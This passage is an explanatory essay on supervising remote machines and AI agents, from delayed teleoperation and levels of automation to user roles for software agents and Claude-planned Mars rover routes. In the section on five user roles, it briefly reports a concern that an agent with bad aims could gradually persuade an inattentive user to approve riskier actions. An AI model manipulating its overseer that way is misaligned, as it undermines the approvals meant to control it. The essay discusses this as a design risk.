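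Force feedback, one of the best features of Goertz's arms, can become a hazard at long range. Sheridan notes that continuous force feedback fails under delay if it goes to the same hand that controls the arm. The operator feels a push from a contact that happened seconds ago, reacts to it, and makes the movement unstable.

Better displays solve some of the problem. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank simulated a vehicle whose signals took one second each way and whose pictures took another eight seconds to send, so the operator's response to a picture reached the vehicle at least ten seconds after the camera took it. Verplank added a symbol to the old picture showing where the vehicle should be by now, based on the commands already sent. With this symbol, an operator completed the course in three minutes, using 23 pictures. Without it, half the course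 took about five minutes and 40 pictures, at extremely low speed.

Verplank called these results preliminary, and his simulated sea had no currents. The results still count against the idea that delay always forces us to hand decisions to the machine, because the operator in his simulation made every decision. But this approach works only if someone can predict what the vehicle will do. A simple model can predict where it will be after two seconds of forward thrust, but not whether a rusty bolt will turn.

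### Why machines couldn't simply act alone

If signals take too long, an obvious answer is to let the robot make all the decisions. This worked in factories because managers had already removed most of the surprises. Elsewhere, early robots had trouble with sensing, planning and goals.

Brooks and Sheridan explained the sensing problem by distinguishing absolute tasks from relative ones. In an absolute task, the object is always in the same place relative to the arm, so the same joint movements work every time. In a relative task, the required action is known, but the machine must first find the object. Their example is a person coming home in the dark, who can reach for the wall switch from memory but may have to search for a table lamp that somebody has moved. Most factory tasks were absolute, and they blamed this difference for the failure of many computer-controlled arms outside factories.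 In 1979, they thought computer vision was too complicated, unreliable and expensive to find arbitrary objects and would probably remain so for many years.

A machine that can see still has to decide what to do. Ferrell and Sheridan, following Ernst, pointed out that an autonomous manipulator needs an internal picture of the world to predict the effects of its actions and choose between them. Even a tiny world gives it a lot to consider. Take a gripper that can be open or closed and two blocks, and let the gripper and each block occupy any position on a grid of ten by ten. The number of combinations is

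2 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000

Searching them all was demanding for a computer in 1967, even though the world contained only two blocks and a wall. A search also covers only the possibilities someone has described to the machine. Sheridan later gave a similar reason why people who wanted to automate everything in space couldn't. Many tasks were unpredictable, and others were so rare that a special device for each would add too much weight and expense.

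The goals were often incomplete too, as instructions usually are. Ferrell and Sheridan sketched a graph of how long a complex task would take as the machine made more of the decisions. For full automation, they left the time "indeterminate but large" because they couldn't specify how versatile the machine would have to be. It would need the same goals and abilities as the supervisor it replaced.

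### The case for a supervisor

Ferrell and Sheridan instead proposed supervisory control, with a computer at each end of the communication link. The computer at the remote site would pursue the operator's short-range goals. The computer next to the operator would simulate the remote machine so that she could see the likely effect of a command without waiting for the signal to return.

This reduces the number of moves, N, in the formula. If two larger commands replace the ten small moves in the earlier example, the operator waits 2 × 3 = 6 seconds instead of 30. The whole task takes about 26 seconds if the machine works as fast as she does and carries out both commands correctly.

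The operator can make the machine's job easier as well. Suppose one block is in the way of the other. If she tells the machine to move the obstructing block first and then the one she wants, it can treat these as two separate problems. Each has

2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000

combinations, a hundredth of the original number. This is perhaps the best argument in the 1967 article, since it has nothing to do with delay. A person who can see at a glance that a block is in the way saves the computer an enormous search.

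On Ferrell and Sheridan's graph, direct control was fastest when the delay was short, and the longer the delay, the larger the share of decisions it was best to leave to the machine. They based the graph on reasoning, not measurements. The early experiments they reported were less clear-cut. In a computer simulation by S. G. McCandlish, operators moved a block from one hole to another, using as few commands as possible. After many hours of practice, they could also use automatic routines, for example to centre the block over the hole.

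The routines reduced the number of commands, but not at first. The operators did worse on the part they still did by hand, apparently because they used the help to make the task easier instead of to improve their score. When a routine had bugs, they often called up the display to check that the system was still working. So the time saved by automation depended partly on how reliable the operators thought it was.

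Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, also reported benefits from supervisory control, both with no delay and with a three-second delay. Their system had three increasingly automatic levels. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* is a preliminary evaluation of a system in which the person and the computer traded control. It reported shorter completion times and a preference for supervisory over manual control.

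Sheridan and Verplank, at MIT, applied the idea to undersea work in a 1978 report that also set out a ten-level scale of automation. Some seabed jobs were always the same, but many differed each time, and no robot could do those alone. Equipment failures at sea were also expensive. The MIT group therefore proposed adding modest computer assistance to teleoperated machines and leaving the planning and harder decisions to people. The group expected that, as computers improved, they would take over some human functions and place greater demands on others.

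Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's summary of this division: "We automate what we understand and can predict". He hoped the human supervisor would take care of the rest. That may be reasonable if the supervisor can pause the job, but it is hard for someone who has been doing very little to take over when something goes wrong.

### The Superman experiments

The original reason for supervisory control was delay, which left open whether it would also help when there was no delay. Thurston Brooks, then a master's student supervised by Sheridan, built a system called SUPERMAN and tested it with no delay and good visibility.

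Brooks compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two of them, the operator set the arm's speed with switches or a joystick. The other two used a master-slave arm, with or without force feedback. The operators had either one or two views of the work. The tasks represented jobs on the seabed: taking a tool from a rack, returning it, removing a nut, collecting samples, operating a valve and digging in plastic beads that stood in for marine soil. For each combination, he measured the average time and the expected number of errors.

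For example, the operator and the computer shared the work of removing a nut. The operator taught the computer the movements once, and it stored them relative to the hand's starting position. She could then guide the hand to a nut at a different angle and start the program, which adjusted the movements to fit. The arm turned the nut and pulled gently. If it met resistance, it turned the nut again, and if the nut came free, it could drop it in a box. The operator found the nut, a task that computers of the time did badly. She could also take back control of the arm while a program was running.

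Brooks and Sheridan concluded that, even under these favourable conditions, supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control except the master-slave arm with force feedback. An operator steering an arm with switches or a joystick gained from handing over routine movements even when she could see the results at once, so delay was not the only reason to supervise. An operator who could move naturally and feel the contact had less to gain, so Goertz's approach still worked well at short range.

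The result applies most directly to tasks with repeatable steps. Teaching the computer to remove one nut would probably take longer than removing it by hand, but it could save time on a flange with twenty nuts. Brooks and Sheridan also estimated that divers worked about four times as fast as the teleoperated systems of the time. Outperforming joystick control was therefore useful, but it didn't show that a supervised arm could match a diver.

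### Direct manipulation against software agents

A similar argument arose over software in the 1990s. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favoured direct manipulation, while Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wanted programs that would act for users while they did other things. They debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

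Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which people select things by pointing, see results immediately and can undo their actions. He showed the audience a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and anyone could see that many had waited far longer. His team first took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but they were groups of young people brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

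His main concern was responsibility. He thought people who understand and control what a system does will be willing to answer for it, while talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages them to blame the computer.

Maes replied that the familiar style of interface dated from a time when a computer held only what its user had put there. Now, she argued, people with little training used computers to reach a constantly changing web, and they had more to keep track of than they could manage, so at some point they would have to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she wouldn't repair it, because she would rather spend her time on something else.

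Kasbah, a system from Maes's group, bought and sold second-hand goods for its users. A user could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9. The user could also tell it to keep the price high until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated by itself. Although Maes was defending autonomous software, Kasbah was quite close to supervisory control, since the user set the goal, the limits and the general strategy.

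Both of them conceded some points. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it. Users still need a good interface, and they must be able to bypass the agent and understand what it does. She also accepted that delegating means losing some control. She had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right.

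Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive programs could work beneath a predictable interface, as a car's engine adjusts itself while the driver presses the pedal. He also praised Firefly, a recommendation service that came out of Maes's work, but said he couldn't find any agents on its website. Maes answered that the agent was there, tracking users' preferences and making suggestions, and that it didn't need a cartoon face. They seem to have disagreed only about what to call Firefly.

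Maes suggested that she and Shneiderman were designing for different people. His users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers might spend a few hours a week on a disorderly web. This explains much of the dispute, but they also disagreed about using human relationships as a model for software. Shneiderman rejected the idea, whereas Maes kept comparing agents to mechanics and travel agents. Neither presented an experiment that compared the two approaches on the same task, and Shneiderman ended by asking for studies of real users doing real work.

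When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's research on supervisory control. He warned that people who can't predict what an automatic system will do may switch it off in an emergency, even if it could help them. He wanted agent designers to help users "monitor and supervise" their agents, and complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to make supervision a topic. Horvitz later took up the debate using LookOut, a meeting-scheduling program that combined automated services with direct manipulation.

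### Did engineers only ever build the extremes?

Engineers were developing systems between teleoperation and full autonomy at the same time as they were developing the two extremes. Before Ferrell and Sheridan published their 1967 article, James Reswick, Harry Mergler and their students at the Case Institute of Technology had already made a computer-run manipulator that a paralysed person could supervise to handle objects such as tableware. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented the subject at an international conference on artificial intelligence in *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*. The Stanford Research Institute housed both the autonomous robot Shakey and Hill and Bliss's supervised arm.

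Some machines in service combined manual and automatic control. Verplank mentions tethered submersibles that already held their depth or heading automatically while a person controlled the rest. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, treats direct and supervisory control as two ends of a spectrum within remotely controlled robotics, so "teleoperated" covers more than one arrangement.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that teleoperation and full automation got more of the attention, while systems between them developed slowly. Ferrell and Sheridan expected practical supervisory manipulators "in the not too distant future" and thought the hardware would not be a major difficulty. Twenty years later, Sheridan still described the understanding of how people and computers cooperate as very primitive. He was setting out research needs, so he had some reason to emphasise the gaps, but the Superman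 report also shows how much work supervised systems required. A supervised arm needs the cameras and controls of a teleoperated one, some of the sensing and planning of an autonomous one, and a way for the person and the computer to pass work back and forth.

Funding was also scarce. NASA had supported teleoperator development in the 1960s as part of its nuclear rocket project, but after that project was cancelled, space teleoperation and supervised robots received little support through the 1970s. Factory robots had customers, but they wanted welding and painting done, and those jobs didn't require a supervisor who could communicate with the arm.

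## What forms of supervision lie between the two?

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the supervision of a machine into five functions: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan also calls instructing "teaching", which fits how Brooks's operator programmed the arm to remove a nut.

The supervisor of the seabed vehicle plans by deciding which parts of the inspection to leave to the vehicle and when it should stop. She teaches it by turning the plan into instructions it can carry out. While it works, she monitors it and makes small adjustments, such as telling it to keep another half metre from the pipe, without taking over the steering. She can intervene by stopping the inspection, giving the vehicle a different task or taking the joystick herself. Afterwards, she may learn that the vehicle tends to mistake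 seaweed for dents, and plan the next dive differently.

The supervisor repeats these functions at different intervals. She may make small adjustments every minute. She intervenes less often, usually by giving the vehicle new instructions, and what she learns may not change her plans until the next dive.

Supervision can also be very simple. In one of Sheridan and Hennessy's examples, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. The doors work automatically, and the operator only overrides them.

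The person and the computer can divide these functions in different ways, even within one plant. At a nuclear power station, automatic systems respond first to the most extreme faults, presumably because there isn't time to consult an operator. For example, they insert rods that stop the reaction, and the operators then take follow-up action. The operators manage less threatening faults entirely by themselves.

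### When does the supervisor have to act?

Suppose the architect's assistant has to take six steps to move her client meeting: find a date, write to the client, cancel the train ticket, buy a new one, cancel the hotel and book another. The architect could supervise the assistant in at least five ways, which differ mainly in when she has to act and what happens if she doesn't.

She could have the assistant stop before each of its six steps and wait for her approval, but the errand would stall whenever she was away from her desk. This gives her the most control over each step, but because she sees each one separately, she might approve a message offering the client Tuesday and only then find out that the cheapest train that day costs 380 euros.

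The architect could approve a plan instead. The assistant might propose offering the client Tuesday at ten, taking the 7:40 train and cancelling the hotel, for a total of 180 euros. She answers once and can see how the steps fit together. But a plan depends on predictions. If the client can only manage Tuesday at four, she may need the hotel after all, so the assistant needs either a new approval or an approved alternative. The assistant also has to make clear that it is asking for approval. Feng and colleagues describe one design in which an agent displays its plan so that the user knows what it intends, then starts work without waiting for comments.

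A third way is to let her veto an action within a time limit. The assistant writes, "I'll send this to the client at 3:30 unless you stop me." If she is busy, the assistant goes ahead without her, which is useful when, for example, a fare is about to rise. However, the assistant treats her silence as consent, when she may be on a plane and not have seen the message.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, use a veto in an interface for supervising uncrewed naval boats. For safety-critical actions, the system acts when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out. They call this "human-approved execution", but if the countdown runs out while the operator is looking at another boat, nobody has approved anything. A veto seems better suited to actions that are easy to undo.

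She could also monitor the assistant and interrupt it if necessary. It works through the errand without pausing while she watches a list of what it is doing. This is faster than approving each step, but it takes her attention for as long as the errand lasts. She also has to interrupt at the right moment. If she stops the assistant after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, she has no ticket. A good stop button should therefore at least show her what remains half finished.

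Finally, she could ask to hear only about exceptions, such as a total above 400 euros or a client who refuses every date. This takes the least of her time, and it may be the only practical choice for someone with many agents. But it works only if the assistant recognises the exceptions. Hearing nothing could mean that the errand went well, that the assistant missed a problem or that it crashed. A short message at the end would rule out a crash, but not a missed problem.

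The architect can choose a different mode for each part of the errand. She might approve the purchases, keep a veto over the message, and hear about the search for dates only if it fails.

### Taking turns or steering together

Engineers also distinguish traded control from shared control. In traded control, one party at a time controls a task and then hands it over, as when a driver lets the car steer itself on the motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit. In shared control, both work on the same task at once, as when the driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the wheel. Which is better for driving remains contested. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the question as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

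Traded control is easy to understand while one party has control, but the handover can be awkward. In Brooks's Superman system, the operator took back control by pulling on the master arm. The computer might have moved the remote arm by then, so the system first had to deal with the mismatch between the two arms' positions.

Shared control avoids the handover, but the system needs a rule for combining two sets of commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier methods amount to the same rule:

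u = (1 − α) × human command + α × robot command

Here u is the robot's action, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control).

Suppose an operator wants a bottle to the right of the gripper and commands a movement of 4 centimetres to the right. The robot wrongly guesses that she wants a box on the left, so its own command is 4 centimetres to the left, or −4. With α = 0.25, the result is

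0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2

so the gripper moves to the right at half the distance she asked for. With α = 0.75, it is

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−4) = −2

and the gripper moves away from the bottle while she is pushing towards it.

A wrong guess about the person's goal is the main way that blending fails. When the guess is right, the same rule corrects an unsteady hand or a clumsy interface. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore proposed that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its guess. In their study, confidence rose as the gripper approached the predicted object:

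confidence = max(0, 1 − d / D)

where d is the remaining distance and D is the distance beyond which the robot has no confidence at all.

The researchers tested two ways of using the robot's confidence to set how much it helped. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used both modes to grasp one of two objects on a table. The researchers made some of the tasks physically hard and had the robot guess wrongly in half of them.

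A task took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but that figure depends on how often the robot guessed wrong. On hard tasks with a correct guess, aggressive help was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that it would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. With only eight participants, that threshold is a rough guide at best, and it would probably change with a different arm or task.

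The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster, although some liked the timid mode even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they had lost control. This did no harm while the robot was heading for the right object, but users who don't know they have stopped steering aren't supervising the robot closely.

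The robot can make fewer wrong guesses by considering the whole path of the person's hand instead of only its current position. In the study, this method identified the right object for much more of each movement. It still has trouble when two objects are in line. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to crossing a crowded room to talk to someone at the back, while people on the way think you are coming to talk to them.

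Designers can also make it easier to recover from a wrong guess. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for correcting a robot while it learns a task, gives the person more control when her command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when she pushes hard. It calculates each one's share of control separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so she can correct the height without taking over the angle. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that the robot's share should also depend on its confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

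Even with better guesses, blending commands can fail, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out, because combining a safe human path with a safe robot path can produce an unsafe one. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the average path runs into the post.

The same difficulty is clearer with the architect's assistant. If the architect wants Tuesday and the assistant recommends Thursday, averaging the two gives Wednesday, when the client leaves on holiday. They can edit a message together, but most of their decisions are choices between separate options. Traded control therefore seems the more useful of the two ideas for software agents.

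*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that switching control completely from one party to the other is mathematically the same as blending with an α that jumps between 0 and 1. The aggressive mode in the experiment came close to this. The difference between switching and blending still matters to the person, who can take her hands off the controls only if she knows that the robot has taken over completely.

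### Ten levels and four stages

Human-factors research traditionally treated each task as belonging either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Intermediate levels of automation offered a way to keep the operator involved. The best-known scale is Sheridan and Verplank's. In the condensed form that most people now use, the levels are roughly:

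1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.
7. It acts automatically and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if she asks.
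9. It acts and informs her only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

Some of the ways to supervise the architect's errand fit easily into Sheridan and Verplank's table. Approving each action is level 5, a timed veto is level 6, and hearing only about exceptions is close to level 9. Approving a plan is harder to place, because the table describes "a single elemental decisive step" and a plan contains many steps. Monitoring with the power to interrupt has no level of its own.

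The original table was also three pages long and showed what the person and the computer each did, with arrows between them. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) complain that the short version has lost much of this. At level 6, for example, the original had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the short version allows only "a restricted time", which could be two seconds.

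*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets designers choose a different level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision.

If we read the ten levels a little loosely, the architect might set up her assistant like this:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Level |
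|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the diaries and looks up fares, and shows her its searches only if she asks | 8 |
| Analysing it | Works out which dates are possible and then tells her | 7 |
| Deciding | Offers her three dates to choose from | 3 |
| Carrying it out | Sends the message after ten minutes unless she stops it | 6 |

The architect has a veto only over sending the message. She has less control than that over how the assistant collects and analyses the information, and more over the choice of date. The average, (8 + 7 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 6, would wrongly suggest that she has a veto throughout.

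van Tuijn and colleagues found a practical use for this kind of mixture. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and started from an eight-level scale developed at NASA, which covers four similar stages: observe, orient, decide and act. At their level 4, the system proposes tasks and the operator selects one. At level 6, the system acts on goals from the operator, who can override an action only once it has begun.

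They first designed one interface for each level and showed them to two experts in naval operations, who had no clear preference. They then combined the levels in a design where the system gathers and filters sensor data at level 6 and labels what it has detected, although the operator can look at the unfiltered picture. The system proposes a ranked list of actions at level 4. Critical actions stay at level 4, while the system carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, at level 6.

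Two more experts evaluated this version, and the researchers concluded that the preferred level depended on the stage and the situation. Four experts are too few to show that mixed levels work better, but the conclusion is plausible, since few people would want the same level of control over a collision-avoidance turn as over a warning shot. The designers also acknowledge that an operator may misunderstand who controls what when several levels operate at once.

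Their scale also labels the operator as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Generally, a person in the loop takes part in each decision, a person on the loop supervises and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. These terms are common but not very precise. For example, the naval operator at level 4 counts as in the loop, even though the system goes ahead with its own proposal if she doesn't choose in time.

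### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

For software agents, Feng and colleagues define five roles for the user, from operator to observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. They compare the roles by imagining how the same agent would handle one request under each. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

A user acting as an operator plans and directs the research herself. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she asks and completes her code. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan and divides the work, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis for herself. She can take over the agent's part at any time.

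As a consultant, the human supervisor answers the agent's questions while it leads the work. She can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly or take over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it can't get past an obstacle without her or needs permission for something consequential. As an observer, she can read its activity log and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise influence the work.

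The consultant and the approver are easy to confuse, so Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. If the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what she wants from the report before writing it. If she is an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. Both users can influence the format, but the consultant can raise something the agent hadn't thought of, while the approver will probably click "yes" unless she strongly dislikes bullet points. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with bad aims could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

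These roles don't correspond exactly to Sheridan and Verplank's levels, because the roles describe a working relationship over a whole task instead of a single decision. Approval is level 5 of 10 on the older scale, but the approver is fourth of Feng and colleagues' five roles and has handed over most of the work. An architect who approves all six steps of her errand has much more control than an approver in Feng and colleagues' sense.

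The word "consultant" can refer to either the AI or the person. *Defining AI Agents* compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and a person calls on it for help with a substantial part of the work. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent calls on the person. A company that says its agent works "at the consultant level" should therefore also say who is consulting whom.

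*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of a company's own agents, adopts the five roles and requires stricter controls as the agent's autonomy increases. The role is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't determine the risk by itself. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs continuously without supervision but isn't very dangerous because it can use only a calculator. They also argue that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user to approve each attempt carry similar risks if approval takes a single click.

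They also suggest a way to measure an agent's autonomy. Testers would first run the agent with no help. If it didn't reach a required success rate, they would let it ask for approvals, then for advice, and so on, until it did. The least help it needed would determine its level of autonomy. However, this seems to bring capability back into a measure that was meant to exclude it. An incompetent agent designed to work alone would fail the first round, and would fail the later ones too if it never asked for help. The test usefully measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but a designer might want the agent to ask for more.

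### Do levels misdescribe joint work?

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues think the idea of levels misleads designers. They argue that levels describe how independent a machine is but omit ways in which people and machines depend on each other when they work together.

One of their objections is that the levels aren't really in order, because a computer that only offers options can have nearly as much power as one that chooses. This could happen if the architect's assistant filters the possible dates before showing her any, and she has no other way to find out what they were. If it showed her only Tuesday and a Saturday, it could more or less choose for her at level 3.

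They also point out that autonomy is always relative to a task. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if we define its task narrowly enough. In the Urban Challenge, an American competition for driverless vehicles, some vehicles found their own way around a course, but none could have gone to the shop and bought groceries. Others could follow a road but not cope with traffic. We could call these partly autonomous, or we could define their task as following an empty road and call them fully autonomous.

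Another objection is that the levels mix two kinds of work. Choosing a train is part of the task, whereas asking for approval and reporting back are ways of working together. The levels also put these activities in sequence, although people often do them at the same time. For example, if a computer must notify someone of an action in time for her to stop it, she has to follow what it does as it works.

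Their alternative is coactive design, which starts from what each party needs from the other. For each step, the designer writes down what the person does, what the computer does and what each depends on the other for. When the architect approves a ticket, she depends on the assistant for the fare, its reasons for choosing that train and how confident it is. The assistant depends on her for the approval and for any limits, such as not travelling on Monday.

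Some of these dependencies are essential. For example, if the assistant is designed to require her approval to buy a ticket, it can't buy one until she approves. Others, which Johnson and colleagues call "soft," improve the work but aren't necessary for it. The assistant might mention that the client is slow to reply, or she might mention that she is running late. In the researchers' observation, support for this kind of help distinguishes great teams from good ones.

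Coactive design has three main requirements: observability (called transparency in the 2011 article), predictability and directability. The architect must be able to see what the assistant is doing, anticipate what it will do next well enough to plan around it, and change its course. The requirements also apply in the other direction. The assistant can help her better if it can see that she is in a meeting and has some idea of when she will answer.

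Johnson and colleagues show what this adds with an example of a design change. Suppose a computer used to list the options and wait for the person to ask it to choose, and now it chooses straight away. Its level of autonomy has risen, but the person has lost some directability, because she can no longer decide when it should choose, and some transparency, because she no longer sees the options. The architect might approve Tuesday without learning that Friday was cheaper and suited the client better.

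This is a good argument for looking beyond the number, but it is less clear that it counts against using levels at all. Johnson and colleagues report no experiment in which designers built better systems with their method than with levels. They also quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", which suggests that some of the trouble comes from how others used the scale.

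The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises the wider dispute over levels of automation. Critics have also said that levels lack a scientific basis, fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley, two human-factors researchers, replied that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change during a task. They also said that levels let researchers test how automation affects people's attention, workload and performance, and that designers have to decide how much to automate in any case.

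The reply seems right about fixed divisions. Nothing in Sheridan and Verplank's list prevents a system from moving from level 6 to level 4 when the stakes rise. The charge of interchangeability is also unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who start from the point that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. But neither reply deals with the assistant that filters the dates before the architect sees them. A designer would need to look at what the filter removes at any level.

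van Tuijn and colleagues make a more modest case for levels, as a shared language for designers, engineers, military commanders and policymakers. They also replaced bare numbers with names such as "task delegation" and "goal delegation", because a number can hide what a level involves. This defence doesn't need levels to be a theory of teamwork. It only needs them to help a commander and an engineer notice that they disagree about whether the boat may act before anyone has replied.

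Designers can use both methods, and the National Academies report treats Johnson's later techniques for analysing interdependence as a promising addition to research on levels. If the architect asks for level 5 for all purchases, a programmer knows to add an approval step, but the level doesn't specify what to put on the screen. Asking what the architect depends on the assistant for at that moment would show that she needs to know whether the ticket is refundable.

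## How do vehicles and robots in service combine autonomy with remote control?

People can help Mars rovers, robotaxis and household robots from a distance, but they do very different jobs for each. The table compares the three, and its last column describes a household robot only while someone is operating it remotely.

| | Mars rover | Robotaxi | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Scientists and engineers on Earth | The passenger | The owner |
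| Who chooses the path? | Planners choose waypoints, and the rover finds its way between them | The vehicle, sometimes with a suggestion from a remote agent | The remote operator |
| Who can stop it? | The rover, since people can't reach it in time | The vehicle, and at some companies a remote agent | The operator, or someone in the home if there is a stop button |
| One-way delay | About 12 minutes at the average distance | Usually 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, where companies disclose it | Not public, but it has to be short |
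| Machines per person | One rover for a team of up to 60 | Not public | One at a time |

### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. In December 2025, Mars was further away, and signals between Earth and the Perseverance rover took about 20 minutes each way.

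A driver with a joystick would therefore have seen a rock 20 minutes after the rover's camera did, and her command to stop would have arrived 20 minutes after that. At its usual speed of about 93 metres an hour, the rover would have gone another 60 metres by then. She could have used the move-and-wait strategy from the early delay experiments, but ten moves would have taken nearly seven hours. The real delay is even longer because the rover isn't in constant contact with Earth. NASA compares this to having at most one phone call a day.

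Rover drivers study images of the terrain and plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. They can also mark zones that it must avoid. Between waypoints, the rover photographs the ground in stereo, assesses the hazards, picks a path and drives. Earlier rovers did these steps in turn, but Perseverance does them in parallel, as *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) describes. Its software looks up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

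*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how far the Perseverance rover has driven in each mode. For about 75% of the first 42 kilometres, it could steer around obstacles by itself. For 23%, it followed a path sent from Earth and ignored its own hazard detection. For less than 1%, it checked for obstacles but would stop at one rather than go round it. The paper also states that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 75% figure. The 75% figure is a better guide to how often the rover could choose its own way.

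The team on Earth also sets the safety limits for the rover's autonomous driving. At first, the software allowed a tilt of no more than 16 degrees. For two months in 2024, the rover couldn't use autonomous navigation because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers later relaxed the limits after testing the change in simulations.

Later that year, Perseverance reached ground so featureless that its cameras couldn't track how far it had moved. It stopped early on two drives, as designed, because a rover that can't measure its progress may be spinning its wheels in sand. For the next drive, planners switched off this protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress, and the ground there was firm. The rover could detect that it had broken a rule, but people who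 knew the reason for the rule had to decide when to relax it.

Since February 2026, the rover has needed less help finding its position. Small errors add up on a long drive, so its estimate could be wrong by up to 35 metres. It might then stop to avoid a hazard that was not nearby, and wait a day or more for people on Earth to work out where it was. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes software that compares the rover's own panorama with an orbital map. The software takes about two minutes to locate the rover to within about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right position every time. The processor it runs on has some faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree.

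### A route drafted by an AI model

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own draft. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers ran these through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

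Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that rover drivers reviewed Claude's route plans and made minor changes, although NASA JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". For example, the drivers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor, where photographs from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Claude hadn't seen those photographs, but NASA says it used the same imagery as human planners.

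The drivers were therefore approving a plan, as the architect could with her assistant. This suits Mars well because a stationary rover loses little while people check its route. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve planning time, but neither organisation gives a timed comparison. Two drives are also too few to show how often such plans would need serious correction.

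The robotic operations team needs the time saved because it has lost many of its engineers. The team, which looks after the rover's driving, arm and sampling equipment, has had up to 60 engineers. Twenty-five left between September 2024 and December 2025, and Maimone and colleagues report that budget cuts allowed the project to replace only 40% of them. Planners still have to learn from a drive afterwards, and they use a NASA JPL visualisation tool to see why the rover chose one path over the others.

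### Advising a robotaxi or driving it

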